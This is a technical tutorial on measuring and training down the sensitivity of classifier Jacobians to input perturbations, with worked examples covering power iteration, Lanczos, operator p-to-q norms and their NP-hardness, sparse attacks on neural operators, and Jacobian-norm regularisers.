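The size of the error depends on the other singular values, so running the same number of rounds on two networks doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose both networks have ten classes and the same σ1, and the starting vector has equal components along all ten singular vectors. In the first network, the other nine singular values are close to zero, and one round gives almost exactly σ1. In the second, they are all 0.7σ1, and one round gives 0.81σ1, so the second network wrongly appears 19% less sensitive.

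A small change between rounds doesn't prove that the estimate is close to σ1. Zhang and colleagues stop when the relative change falls below a threshold, which is the rule in the pseudocode. If the small classifier's run began almost along x2, at (0.0001, 1), the first two estimates would both be about 1.414, differing by only one part in 90,000. With a threshold of one in 10,000, the run would stop there and return approximately σ2. Without that rule, it would reach 4.99 after four rounds. A random start in two dimensions is this close to x2 about once in 16,000 runs. Starting exactly at (0, 1) would give √2 in every round. Running the algorithm from several random starts and keeping the largest estimate makes this failure very unlikely.

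### Upper bounds with a stated probability

A random vector can also give an upper bound that is probably correct. Let X have independent standard normal entries. Its component along v1 is also standard normal, and ‖JX‖ is at least σ1 times the absolute value of that component. The component is rarely very small, so multiplying ‖JX‖ by a large enough factor θ nearly always gives a number above σ1. The chance of failure is at most 0.80/θ, so θ = 16 limits it to 5%. With three independent random vectors, using the largest ‖JX‖ gives the same limit with θ = 2.17.

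Naumov, Rakhuba and colleagues (2025), in *On Upper Bounds for the Matrix Spectral Norm*, use three products differently. Their Counterbalance estimator combines the step-4 estimate from one round of power iteration with an independent random product:

θ √( (‖JᵀJX₁‖ / ‖JX₁‖)² + ‖JX₂‖² )

The required θ is 1.76 for a 5% risk of ending up below σ1, 3.00 for 1% and 6.45 for 0.1%. These values hold for every matrix, so the user doesn't need to know anything about the singular values.

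The two terms are weak at different stable ranks, so each compensates for the other. The stable rank is the sum of all squared singular values divided by σ1². If it is close to 1, one singular value dominates and a single round of power iteration is accurate. If it is large, ‖JX₂‖ is almost certainly far above σ1. In the small classifier, the stable rank is 1.07. If X₁ points along (1, 1) and ‖JX₂‖² takes its average value of 29, the bound is about 13, or 2.5 times the true norm.

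At high stable rank the bound is very loose. Naumov and colleagues scaled their test matrices to a spectral norm of 1 and measured the average error at a 5% risk. The error was 1.01 for a matrix with a stable rank of 1.15, and 25.82 for the Jacobian of a convolutional layer with a stable rank of about 220. The version with three random vectors had an error of 36.78 on the same layer. A ten-class Jacobian can't have a stable rank above 10, so the typical Counterbalance bound stays below about six times σ1.

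All of these bounds apply to the Jacobian at one input, but the guaranteed radius needs a bound over a whole neighbourhood.

### Doing without the transpose

Compiled code may return Jv, or outputs from which a user can compute it by finite differences, but offer no way to obtain Jᵀu. Bresch, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Matrix-free stochastic calculation of operator norms without using adjoints*, replace the reverse pass with a random search. Each step works as follows:

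1. Draw a random unit vector x at a right angle to the current v.
2. Compute Jx. (Jv is already available from the previous step.)
3. Find the number τ that maximises ‖J(v + τx)‖ / ‖v + τx‖.
4. Replace v with v + τx, rescaled to length one.

Step 3 has an exact solution. With a = Jv·Jx and b = ‖Jx‖² − ‖Jv‖²,

τ = sign(a) ( b/(2|a|) + √(b²/(4a²) + 1) )

In the small classifier, take v = (1, 1)/√2 and x = (1, −1)/√2. Then a = 12.5 and b = 0, so τ = 1 and the new v is (1, 0), which is the exact answer. One step is always enough in two dimensions, because only one line is perpendicular to v.

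Bresch and colleagues prove that the random search's estimate reaches the spectral norm with probability one, but in high dimensions a random x is nearly always a poor choice, so progress is slow. They compared the search with power iteration on a 2,500-input version of the Radon transform, which turns an object into the measurements of a CT scanner. Power iteration settled at 1.95038 after about ten rounds. The random search took 9,800 steps to reach that value and 40,000 to settle at 1.95098. The results differ because the software's transpose was slightly inexact. For a neural network, a reverse pass gives the transpose product to rounding accuracy, so the random search makes sense only when gradients are unavailable.

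An even simpler option is to test random directions and keep the largest gain. Zhang and colleagues estimated F this way, without access to gradients. For a ResNet-18 on medical images, the average estimate was 0.0056, compared with 5.95 when using gradients. On CIFAR-100 images, it was 0.0032, compared with 0.73. The medical images still had the higher estimate, but the ratio between the two datasets fell from about eight to less than two.

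### Ten classes, a thousand classes, a vocabulary

Power iteration isn't always the cheapest method. A reverse pass with a weight of 1 on one class and 0 on the others returns that class's row of J. With K classes, K reverse passes therefore give the whole Jacobian, and the K by K matrix JJᵀ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as JᵀJ. For the small classifier,

JJᵀ = [9 9 9; 9 10 8; 9 8 10]

Each row adds up to 27, so (1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 27, and σ1 = √27.

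Computing the full Jacobian for ten classes takes ten reverse passes, the same number of products as five rounds of power iteration. This exact method also gives every singular value and the gaps between them, and the centred Jacobian follows by subtraction. Its ten passes can run in parallel, whereas each round of power iteration depends on the previous one. In a small example in the JAX documentation, 128 reverse products took 70.5 milliseconds one at a time and 3.5 milliseconds as a batch. There is therefore little reason to use power iteration for measurement on CIFAR-10.

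For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the exact method takes 1,000 reverse passes, while 20 rounds of power iteration take 40 matrix-vector products. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values, so its Jacobian has about 150 million entries and fills 600 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. Power iteration stores only a few vectors. The exact method is rarely practical for a language model, which has one logit for every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more. It can be practical if the input under study is short, because forward mode can then build J column by column.

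Zhang and colleagues offer both methods for F, but their power iteration first computes the gradients for all K classes, so it avoids only the small eigenvalue problem and saves no reverse passes.

### Keeping more than the latest vector

*Randomized block Krylov methods for approximating extreme eigenvalues* (2021) places power iteration in a larger family of methods. Repeated multiplication by JᵀJ produces the vectors v, JᵀJv, (JᵀJ)²v and so on, and power iteration uses only the last of them. The Lanczos method, from the late 1940s, finds the best estimate among all their linear combinations, so it is at least as accurate as power iteration for the same starting vector and number of multiplications.

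A tutorial on ICLR Blogposts gives the steps for another kind of matrix. For JᵀJ, each round multiplies the latest vector by JᵀJ, subtracts the product's components along the last two vectors, and rescales the remainder to get the next vector. The component along the latest vector goes on the diagonal of a small matrix, and the remainder's length before rescaling goes next to the diagonal. The largest eigenvalue of the small matrix estimates σ1².

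Starting from (1, 1)/√2 in the small classifier, the first product has a component of 14.5 along the start and leaves a remainder of length 12.5 along (1, −1)/√2. The second product adds another 14.5 to the diagonal. The small matrix is then

[14.5 12.5; 12.5 14.5]

Its eigenvalues are 27 and 2, so two rounds give both singular values exactly, where power iteration is still slightly low.

According to *Improved Analyses of the Randomized Power Method and Block Lanczos Method* (2015), reaching a relative error of ε takes on the order of (log n)/ε rounds with power iteration and (log n)/√ε with a block version of Lanczos. For a 1% error, ignoring constants, power iteration needs ten times as many rounds. Both counts include a factor of log n, and *Uniform Error Estimates for the Lanczos Method* (2020) cites a proof that in the worst case any method of this kind needs on the order of log n rounds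 before its estimate is meaningful.

Block methods start from several random vectors and orthogonalize them after each multiplication, because otherwise all of them would turn towards v1. Near-ties between σ1 and σ2 then matter much less. With a block of two, convergence to the leading pair depends on σ3/σ2, so a σ2/σ1 of 0.99 is harmless if σ3 is much smaller than σ2. Randomized range finding, a block method, uses a few rounds to find the space in which J acts most strongly, then computes an exact singular value decomposition within that space.

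In *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, Chung and Kim (2026) applied power iteration to 26 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. They used 32 random directions, five power iterations and 100 images, which took 5 to 10 minutes per encoder on one graphics card. The exact method would have taken one reverse pass per feature, or 2,048 per image for a standard ResNet-50.

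They computed (Σσi)² / Σσi² from the 32 singular values to measure how evenly an encoder's sensitivity is spread. This ratio is close to 1 if one direction dominates and 32 if all are equal. Its average over images ranged from 14.1 to 29.9 and had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy at matching shapes to positions. Three standard measures of how evenly the features themselves are distributed had correlations of 0.11 or less. With 32 directions the ratio cannot exceed 32, and untrained networks averaged 30.9 on noise images, so differences near the top may be larger than they appear. The ratio also doesn't reflect scale, since doubling J doubles the spectral norm but leaves the ratio unchanged.

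### Common faults

In exact arithmetic, the estimate never falls from one round to the next. If it does, the products are being computed incorrectly, often because the network contains layers that behave differently during training.

Dropout switches off a random set of units on every pass and scales up the rest. If it stays on, Jv and Jᵀu come from different networks. If the three-unit network used dropout at a rate of 50%, which doubles the surviving units, its spectral norm at (1, 1) would be 10.4, 2.83 or 0, depending on which units survived, and never the correct 5.20. Estimates would jump between rounds and could exceed the true norm, so they would no longer be lower bounds. A mismatched transpose can cause errors even without randomness. In an example from Bresch and colleagues, rotating a 25 by 25 picture by 45 degrees involves interpolation, so rotating it back isn't the exact transpose.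 Power iteration with the reverse rotation gave a norm of 1.00, when the correct value was 1.17.

Batch normalization rescales the values of each unit to a standard spread. In training mode it takes the mean and spread from the current batch, so a picture's logits depend on the other pictures in the batch. In a batch of two pictures, a unit in a fully connected layer gets the normalized values +1 and −1 whenever its two original values differ clearly. The derivative through that layer is then close to zero, and the network appears almost completely insensitive to its input. Switching the model to inference mode, as Chung and Kim did, fixes both problems.

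Batches can cause another error in inference mode if the code rescales the whole batch as one long vector instead of each picture's v separately. Power iteration then runs on a matrix with the pictures' Jacobians along its diagonal, and the result converges to the largest spectral norm in the batch.

At a kink, where a ReLU's sum is exactly zero, most libraries set the derivative to 0 by convention. At (2, 1) in the three-unit network, this gives a spectral norm of 5.20, although an arbitrarily small step across the line raises it to 6.67. Inputs exactly on a kink are rare, but many inputs lie close to one. Repeating the estimate at a few nearby points shows whether the result is stable.

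Low precision harms finite differences most. If a step of length 0.001 is spread evenly over 3,072 colour values, each value changes by about 0.00002. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in deep learning, neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.004 apart, so the perturbed picture rounds back to the original and the estimated sensitivity is zero. Automatic differentiation avoids this failure, but bfloat16's relative spacing of almost 1% is still too coarse for a stopping threshold of 0.01%. Running the estimate in 32-bit arithmetic is safer.

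The last fault is in reporting only an average over many inputs, as papers often do. The average is reasonable for comparing typical sensitivity, but it can hide the inputs that are easiest to attack. If 99 inputs have a spectral norm of 1 and one has a norm of 100, the average is 1.99. Averaging reciprocals is worse, because inputs with eigenvalues near zero can dominate the result. For a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report an average largest eigenvalue of F of 0.09 and an average reciprocal of 97,685.6. If every picture had the same eigenvalue, the average reciprocal would be about 11, so pictures with eigenvalues near zero must account for nearly all of the reported value. Reporting the maximum and a few high percentiles alongside the average would reveal the most sensitive inputs tested, although the maximum over a test set is only a lower bound on the maximum over all inputs.

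## Perturbations limited by other norms

The spectral norm measures worst-case sensitivity to perturbations of limited Euclidean length, but many attacks work under a different limit. RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 track, for example, limits the change to each colour value separately, so the allowed changes fill a cube instead of a ball. This cube has 3,072 dimensions, so its corners are √3072, or about 55, times as far from its centre as its faces are. Other attacks change only a few pixels, but by a large amount.

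The choice of limit can reverse a comparison between two classifiers. Suppose one classifier's score has a gradient of s on a single colour value and zero on the rest, while the other's has a gradient of s/55 on every colour value. Both gradients have length s, so the spectral norms are equal. If every colour value can move by ε, the first score changes by at most sε and the second by at most 55sε. If only one colour value can move by ε, the maximum changes are sε and sε/55.

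### A norm for the input and a norm for the output

The p-norm of a vector v is (Σ|v_i|^p)^(1/p). For p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute values, for p = 2 it is the Euclidean length, and as p grows towards infinity it approaches the largest absolute value. The p-to-q operator norm of J is the largest q-norm that Jv can have when the p-norm of v is one:

‖J‖_{p→q} = max ‖Jv‖_q over all v with ‖v‖_p = 1

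Here p describes the attacker's limit and q describes how to measure the change in the logits. Roth and colleagues list the nine most common combinations. With the small classifier's values added, they are:

| Limit on the input change | Sum of logit changes (q = 1) | Euclidean length (q = 2) | Largest logit change (q = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change (p = 1) | largest column sum: 9 | longest column: 5.20 | largest entry: 3 |
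| Euclidean length (p = 2) | NP-hard: 9 | top singular value: 5.20 | longest row: 3.16 |
| Each coordinate (p = ∞) | NP-hard: 9 | NP-hard: 5.39 | largest row sum: 4 |

All the sums and entries are absolute values. The local constants that Shi and colleagues bounded belong in the bottom right corner.

The top row is simple because a change with a 1-norm of one is a weighted average of unit changes to single coordinates (with either sign), and the average can't move the logits further than the most effective of those changes. The 1-to-2 norm is therefore the furthest that a unit change in a single colour value can move the logits, to first order. The number of changed pixels isn't a norm, since doubling a change leaves the count the same. But if an attacker can change k colour values by up to ε each, the logits move by at most kε times the 1-to-2 norm, again to first order.

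### The best change for a single gradient

For one score with gradient g, an input change δ has the first-order effect Σ g_i δ_i. If each δ_i can be at most ε in size, each term is at most ε|g_i|, and δ_i = ε sign(g_i) reaches that maximum for every term at once. The best change is therefore

δ = ε sign(g), with effect ε‖g‖₁

When g is the gradient of the loss, this is the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack from the DeepFool comparison.

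In the small classifier, B's logit has gradient (3, 1). With a budget of 0.1, the best change under a per-coordinate limit is (0.1, 0.1), which raises B's logit by 0.4. Under a Euclidean limit, the best change points along (3, 1) and raises it by 0.32. Under a 1-norm limit, the whole budget goes to x1, for a rise of 0.3. Roth and colleagues derive one formula for all these cases. When the p-norm of the change is limited and 1/p + 1/p* = 1, the best change has entries proportional to sign(g_i)|g_i|^(p*−1), and its effect is the budget times ‖g‖_{p*}. Under a per-coordinate limit, the distance to a class boundary is therefore the gap between the two logits divided by the 1-norm of the gap's gradient, instead of its Euclidean length.

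The sign direction differs more from v1 when a gradient has a few large entries and many small ones. Suppose a single score has 101 inputs, and its gradient g is 10 for the first input and 1 for each of the other 100. The Jacobian has one row, so v1 points along g. If each input can move by at most 0.01, a change along v1 reaches the limit on the first input when the others have moved by only 0.001, and it changes the score by 0.20. Moving every input by 0.01 in the sign direction changes the score by 1.10. The angle between the two directions is 39 degrees.

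In this example, the signs of v1's entries give the best direction under a per-coordinate limit, but this can fail for matrices with several rows. For the small classifier, v1 and its signs are both (1, 0), with a gain of 5.20. The best direction is (1, 1) or (1, −1), 45 degrees away, with a gain of √29, or about 5.39.

### Why some of the norms are NP-hard

The maximum over a cube always occurs at a corner, because ‖Jv‖_q is a convex function of v. A cube in n dimensions has 2^n corners, and Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞*, give a short proof that no shortcut works for every matrix unless P = NP. Take any network of nodes and links, and build a matrix with one column per node and one row per link. Each row has 1 at one end of its link, −1 at the other end and 0 elsewhere. A corner of the cube gives every node a value of 1 or −1,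 which sorts the nodes into two groups. Multiplying by the matrix then gives ±2 for each link between the groups and 0 for each link within a group. The ∞-to-q norm is therefore

2 × (largest possible number of links between the groups)^(1/q)

If a triangle's vertices are split into two groups, at most 2 edges run between the groups, so the ∞-to-1 norm is 4. Finding this maximum for a general graph is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

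Daureen Steinberg had already proved that the p-to-q norm is NP-hard whenever p is larger than q, which covers all three hard entries in the table. Steinberg also conjectured that only three cases are easy: p = 1, q = ∞, and p = q = 2. *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (Objois and Vladu, 2025) still lists these as the only known easy cases for arbitrary matrices. The three hard entries can be approximated within a constant factor, since according to *Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and Guruswami, 2018), algorithms can do this when p is at least q and 2 lies between them.

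Having few classes also makes it practical to compute the ∞-to-1 norm exactly. The sum of absolute logit changes equals the largest weighted sum of the changes in which every class has a weight of 1 or −1. For a fixed set of weights u, the largest weighted sum under a per-coordinate limit of 1 is ‖Jᵀu‖₁, by the formula for a single gradient. The norm is the largest of these values over all u. Ten classes require trying only 512 sets of weights, since reversing every sign in u leaves ‖Jᵀu‖₁ unchanged, but 1,000 classes have far too many sets to try.

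### The generalized power method

Boyd (1974), in *The power method for l^p norms*, extended power iteration to other exponents. The method uses the same two products as before but rescales the vectors differently:

1. Choose a starting vector v with a p-norm of one.
2. Compute w = Jv. Its q-norm is the current estimate.
3. Turn w into class weights u with entries sign(w_i)|w_i|^(q−1), divided by ‖w‖_q^(q−1).
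4. Compute z = Jᵀu, the gradient of the logits' weighted sum.
5. Replace v with the best unit change for the gradient z, which has entries sign(z_i)|z_i|^(p*−1), divided by ‖z‖_{p*}^(p*−1).
6. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops rising.

If p = q = 2, steps 3 and 5 only divide by the length, so the method is ordinary power iteration. If p = ∞, step 5 sets v to sign(z). If q = ∞, step 3 puts all the weight on the logit that changed most. As Roth and colleagues point out, PGD has a similar structure, except that the loss determines u.

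For the small classifier's ∞-to-2 norm, starting at v = (1, 0.2) gives w = (3, 3.2, 2.8), which has length 5.20, and z ≈ (5.19, 0.08). Both entries of z are positive, so the new v is (1, 1), and the next estimate is the correct value, 5.39. Starting at v1 would fail, because z would be (5.20, 0) and v would stay at (1, 0).

The estimate never falls, because step 3 chooses weights for which the weighted sum of the logit changes equals ‖w‖_q, and step 5 chooses the input change that raises this sum most. But it can stop at a local maximum. Gautier, Hein and Tudisco (2020), in *Computing the norm of nonnegative matrices and the log-Sobolev constant*, state that the method is not guaranteed to converge to the true norm for general matrices. It converges to the true norm from any positive starting vector if the matrix has no negative entries, q is smaller than p, both exponents lie strictly between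 1 and infinity, and a mild condition on the pattern of zeros holds.

Classifier Jacobians rarely qualify, because each non-zero column of a centred Jacobian sums to zero and so contains both signs. Objois and Vladu note that flipping the signs of whole rows and columns is allowed, since it doesn't change the norm. With these flips, a two-class Jacobian qualifies because its two centred rows are opposites of each other, but a Jacobian with three or more classes usually still doesn't.

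*Estimating the matrix p-norm* (Higham, 1992) chooses the starting vector more carefully for the case p = q. For a matrix with n columns, the resulting estimate is always within a factor of n^(1−1/p) of the true norm, and it nearly always reaches the requested accuracy. The worst-case guarantee is weak, since the factor is about 55 for p = 2 and n = 3,072.

Using several starting vectors also helps. Higham and Tisseur (2000), in *A block algorithm for matrix 1-norm estimation*, studied the 1-to-1 version, which the standard numerical library LAPACK uses when a matrix is available only through products. In one 10 by 10 example, iterating two vectors together gave an estimate of 1.77 when the true norm was 8.87, but replacing a redundant vector with a random one led to the exact norm. On 1,000 inverses of random 100 by 100 matrices, the improved algorithm came within 1% of the norm 86% of the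 time with one vector and 99% of the time with five.

### A two-by-two failure

Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, give a very small matrix on which the method often fails:

A = diag(2, 1)

Its 2-to-∞ norm is the length of its longest row, which is 2. The method starts with a random vector (a, b) whose entries are independent and normally distributed. Step 2 gives (2a, b), and step 3 keeps only the larger entry. If |b| is more than twice |a|, the second entry is larger, so u = (0, ±1), z = (0, ±1) and v = (0, ±1). Every later round gives the same vector, so the method returns 1.

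The direction of (a, b) is uniformly random, and the method fails if it is within arctan(1/2), or 26.6 degrees, of the second axis. This happens with probability 26.6/90, or about 0.295. Ordinary power iteration on the same matrix almost never fails, because it keeps a small component along the first axis and that component grows, whereas step 3 with q = ∞ discards it.

Five independent starts would reduce the failure rate here to about 0.2%, but a large matrix has many more rows where the method can get stuck. Once the method has chosen a row, v points along it, and the method moves to another row only if that row's component along v is larger than the current row's length. If all the rows are at right angles to each other, the method never leaves the first row it chooses.

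### Estimating the largest column with random signs

TwINEst, the estimator that Tsyganov and colleagues propose, looks at all the rows at once. They write the Jacobian with pixels as rows, which is Jᵀ, and the 2-to-∞ norm of Jᵀ equals the 1-to-2 norm of J. In terms of J, the task is to find the longest column, and the squared lengths of the columns are the diagonal entries of JᵀJ. TwINEst estimates them as follows:

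1. Draw a vector x that has a random 1 or −1 for every colour value.
2. Compute JᵀJx with one forward and one reverse product, and multiply each entry by the matching entry of x.
3. Repeat with new random vectors and average the results.
4. Find the largest entry of the average, and compute the length of that column exactly with one more product.

Entry i in step 2 is the squared length of column i plus the dot products of column i with every other column, each with a random sign. The random terms average to zero. Step 4 removes the remaining noise from the reported value, so the only possible error is choosing the wrong column. The estimate therefore never exceeds the true norm. For diag(2, 1), the columns are perpendicular, so there is no noise, and a single random vector gives (4, 1) and the correct norm of 2.

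The number of random vectors needed for a reliable choice grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the largest squared length and the next one. A variant, TwINEst++, uses part of its computation to find the subspace in which JᵀJ acts most strongly. It computes that subspace's share of the diagonal exactly and uses random signs only for the rest, which reduces the growth to 1/Δ.

Tsyganov and colleagues tested the methods on a Jacobian of a WideResNet-16-10 trained on CIFAR-100. The Jacobian has 3,072 columns, one per input colour value, and 100 rows, one per class. Averaged over 500 trials, TwINEst++ converged fastest, and the generalized power method did not converge to the right value. The advantage of TwINEst++ makes sense because so many columns with only 100 entries each must overlap a great deal, which makes the plain random-sign estimate noisy.

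The test shows the estimators' accuracy more than their savings in computation, since a hundred reverse passes would give this entire Jacobian and the exact answer. The estimators are more useful with thousands of classes, or as a training penalty, where a rough value from a few products with the Jacobian is enough.

### When a few inputs carry the sensitivity

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) show how the distribution of column lengths affects attacks that change only a few inputs. They trained four types of neural operator, the kind of network that Sun attacked, to predict pressure and flow in a heat exchanger from 102 inputs: the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the heating at 100 points along the wall. All four regression models had errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on ordinary test cases.

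The attack could replace a few inputs with any values within one standard deviation of their training averages. It used differential evolution, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate attacks and needs no gradients. An attack succeeded if it changed the predicted fields by more than 30%.

To describe how evenly sensitivity was spread, Roy and colleagues took the length s_i of each Jacobian column and computed

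d_eff = (Σs_i)² / Σs_i²

This is Chung and Kim's ratio with column lengths in place of singular values, so here it runs from 1 to 102. The longest column must be at least Σs_i / d_eff, so their averages also give a rough lower bound on the 1-to-2 norm:

| Model | Mean column length | d_eff | Longest column, at least | Success, 1 input | Success, 3 inputs | Success, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
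| POD-DeepONet | 0.0003 | 1.02 | 0.030 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 0.0008 | 4.35 | 0.019 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| MIMONet | 0.0023 | 31.9 | 0.0073 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |
| NOMAD | 0.0022 | 31.3 | 0.0072 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |

The two models with the highest mean column length were the hardest to attack through one input, so the mean is a poor predictor of vulnerability to such attacks here. The same means imply Frobenius norms between about 0.030 and 0.042, so the models had similar total sensitivity and differed mainly in how they spread it across the inputs. Ranking the models by the success rate of attacks on one input gives the same order as ranking them by the bound on the longest column.

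When an attacker can change three inputs, the concentration of the sensitivity no longer predicts the damage on its own. POD-DeepONet has only one sensitive direction, so changing more inputs adds little. S-DeepONet has about four sensitive inputs, and an attacker who can change three of them nearly always succeeds. The inputs along the wall that the search chose for S-DeepONet closely matched the longest columns of its Jacobian (correlation 0.99). Roy and colleagues conclude that predicting the damage requires both the concentration and the magnitude of the sensitivity. They also credit POD-DeepONet's design with limiting its error, because it builds every prediction from 32 fixed patterns.

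Random changes of the same size succeeded in at most 8.7% of cases, so the attacks depended on finding the right inputs. But the evidence comes from four models of one heat exchanger, and the Jacobian summaries don't explain all the results. MIMONet and NOMAD have almost the same mean column length and the same d_eff, yet attacks on ten inputs succeeded 36% of the time against one and 62% against the other.

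## Training a classifier to have a small spectral norm

A network's weights determine its Jacobian at every input, so training can reduce the spectral norm as well as fit the labels. The most direct method adds a penalty to the classification loss. Roth and colleagues minimise the average, over the training images, of

loss(x, y) + (λ/2) σ1(x)²

where σ1(x) is the spectral norm of the Jacobian at image x and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

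### Differentiating the largest singular value

Gradient descent needs the derivative of σ1 with respect to the weights. This looks awkward, because changing the weights changes u1 and v1 as well as J. Since σ1 = uᵀJv, a small change in the weights gives

dσ1 = uᵀ(dJ)v + (du)ᵀJv + uᵀJ(dv)

But Jv = σ1u, so the middle term is σ1 times the dot product of du and u. A vector of fixed length can only move at right angles to itself, so this dot product is zero. The last term vanishes for the same reason, which leaves uᵀ(dJ)v. Each training step can therefore treat the singular vectors as constants:

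1. Run power iteration at each image in the batch to find u and v.
2. Hold u and v fixed and compute uᵀJv.
3. Differentiate this number with respect to the weights and multiply by λσ1.

If power iteration stops early, the training step still reduces the sensitivity along the v it found, but v may not be the most sensitive direction.

In the small classifier, the derivative of σ1²/2 with respect to the entries of J is σ1u1v1ᵀ, which is 3 for each entry in the x1 column and 0 for each entry in the x2 column. If the entries could change freely, a step of size 0.1 would reduce each entry in the x1 column from 3 to 2.7 and lower σ1 from 5.20 to 4.68. Further steps would keep shrinking the x1 column until σ1² had fallen from 27 to 2. If the classification loss kept the logits at (1, 0.5, 0) during these steps, the distance to B would still be 0.5, because x1 never affected it. Penalising the centred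 Jacobian instead would act on the x2 column from the start.

The penalty also has a blind spot in ReLU networks. At (1, 1), the third hidden unit of the three-unit network is off, so the derivative of σ1 with respect to that unit's weights is zero, although the unit raises the spectral norm to 6.67 only 0.71 away. Roth and colleagues offer a second version of the penalty that replaces the Jacobian with a real step of length ε:

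(λ/2) ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖²

Within one linear region, this version equals the original penalty times ε². The two differ when a step is long enough to leave the region. In the three-unit network, a step of 1.75 along +x1 switches on the third unit, so the derivative now includes that unit's weights. The step moves the logits by 10.03, or 5.73 per unit of length. Roth and colleagues found this version slightly more stable numerically. They list a step length of 1.75 in their settings for the spectral penalty, so they probably trained with this version.

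Most of the computation is in power iteration, which takes two products with the Jacobian per round for every image. Roth and colleagues say the total is comparable to that of adversarial training with PGD. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) count two passes through the network per batch for ordinary training and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. By the same count, the ten steps that Roth and colleagues use would take 22 passes, eleven times as many as ordinary training.

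### What the cheaper penalties control

Several other penalties need far less computation, but they limit different quantities. For the small classifier and the three-unit network behind it, the quantities are:

| Penalised quantity | Value at (1, 1) | Extra products per image |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the loss gradient, if A is correct | 0.121 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm of J | 5.39 | 1 |
| Spectral norm of J | 5.20 | 2 per round |
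| Spectral norms of the two weight matrices | 1.73 and 5.34 | 0 |

**Loss gradient.** This penalty limits how fast the loss rises along one direction, Jᵀ(p − y). It can miss sensitive directions that don't raise the loss at the input itself. As with F, a network can also reduce it by becoming more confident, without moving any boundary. (The penalties on J have the opposite loophole. Halving all the logits halves every singular value without moving a boundary, although the cross-entropy loss resists this because it favours large margins.)

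The penalty requires double backpropagation, since training has to differentiate a gradient. In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019) avoided this by estimating the gradient's length from finite differences. They trained ImageNet networks in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards and reported robustness competitive with adversarial training, whereas earlier work on such penalties had mixed results.

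Hoffman and colleagues use a random projection to estimate the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared singular values. They draw a random unit vector u in logit space, compute Jᵀu with one reverse pass, and multiply its squared length by the number of classes. The average over all u equals the squared norm. In the small classifier, choosing u along the A, B and C axes gives estimates of 27, 30 and 30. Their average is 29, which is the sum of the squared singular values, 27 and 2.

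Jacobians with the same Frobenius norm can have different worst cases. A Jacobian with nine singular values of 1 and a Jacobian with a single singular value of 3 both have a Frobenius norm of 3, but the second can stretch an input change three times as much. The squared Frobenius penalty can also fall without the worst case improving. Suppose a ten-class network starts with one singular value of 3 and nine of 1, and training removes the nine small ones because classification doesn't need them. The penalty halves, from 18 to 9, but σ1 is still 3.

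For this reason, Roth and colleagues expect the Frobenius penalty to protect less well than the spectral one, but they didn't include the Frobenius penalty in their experiments. (They describe the Frobenius norm as the sum of the singular values, when it is the square root of the sum of their squares, but the argument works either way.) A strong enough Frobenius penalty still forces σ1 down, since σ1 cannot exceed the Frobenius norm.

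Anton Johansson and colleagues, like Roth and colleagues, proposed penalising the exact spectral norm of the whole network's Jacobian instead of an upper bound. Johansson's proposal dates from 2022.

**Weight matrices.** Yuichi Yoshida and Takeru Miyato proposed in 2017 to penalise the sum of the squared spectral norms of the weight matrices. The product of the norms is an upper bound on σ1 at every input. The norms don't depend on the image, so power iteration only has to run once per layer for the whole batch. One round per training step is usually enough because the weights change slowly.

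This penalty's weakness is that the layer product is a loose bound. Roth and colleagues also object that penalizing the weights would penalize the network for being steep where there are no images. An ideal robust classifier would have logits that are nearly constant around each class's images and change sharply in the empty space between classes. Its Jacobian would be close to zero at every image, but its weights would need large norms to produce the sharp transitions.

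*DREG* (2026) lies between the two approaches. For each layer, it multiplies the squared length of each unit's weight row by the squared slope of that unit's activation at the current input, then adds up the results. With ReLU, the slope is 1 or 0, so only units that are on contribute to the sum. In the three-unit network, the first layer contributes 2 instead of 4 because the third unit is off. The penalty depends on the data, but it treats layers separately, so it doesn't measure whether the layers' sensitive directions line up.

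### Adversarial training as an operator-norm penalty

Adversarial training trains the network on attacked images, without an explicit penalty on a norm. Roth and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it still amounts to penalising an operator norm of the Jacobian.

Their theorem covers attacks with a p-norm limit and an attack loss measured by the q-norm, where p and q are each 1, 2 or infinity. The proof is easiest to follow for the Euclidean case. The attacker looks for an input change δ, no longer than ε, that moves the logits as far as possible:

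maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If the whole ball of radius ε lies in one linear region, the distance is exactly ‖Jδ‖. Its gradient with respect to δ is Jᵀu, where u is Jδ rescaled to length one. PGD adds a multiple α of the rescaled gradient to δ and then projects the result back into the ball. As α grows without limit, the old δ makes up a vanishing share of the sum, and the projection returns

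δ = ε Jᵀu / ‖Jᵀu‖

Each attack step multiplies by J, rescales, multiplies by Jᵀ and rescales again, which is one round of power iteration. The attack converges to εv1, where the distance between clean and attacked logits is εσ1. Adding λ times this distance to the classification loss therefore adds a penalty of λεσ1. For other values of p and q, the attack step becomes a round of the generalized power method.

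The theorem has three conditions, and they matter to very different degrees in practice.

The unlimited step size is the least troubling. When Roth and colleagues increased the step size α in ordinary adversarial training, robustness rose at first and then levelled off, so very large steps did no harm.

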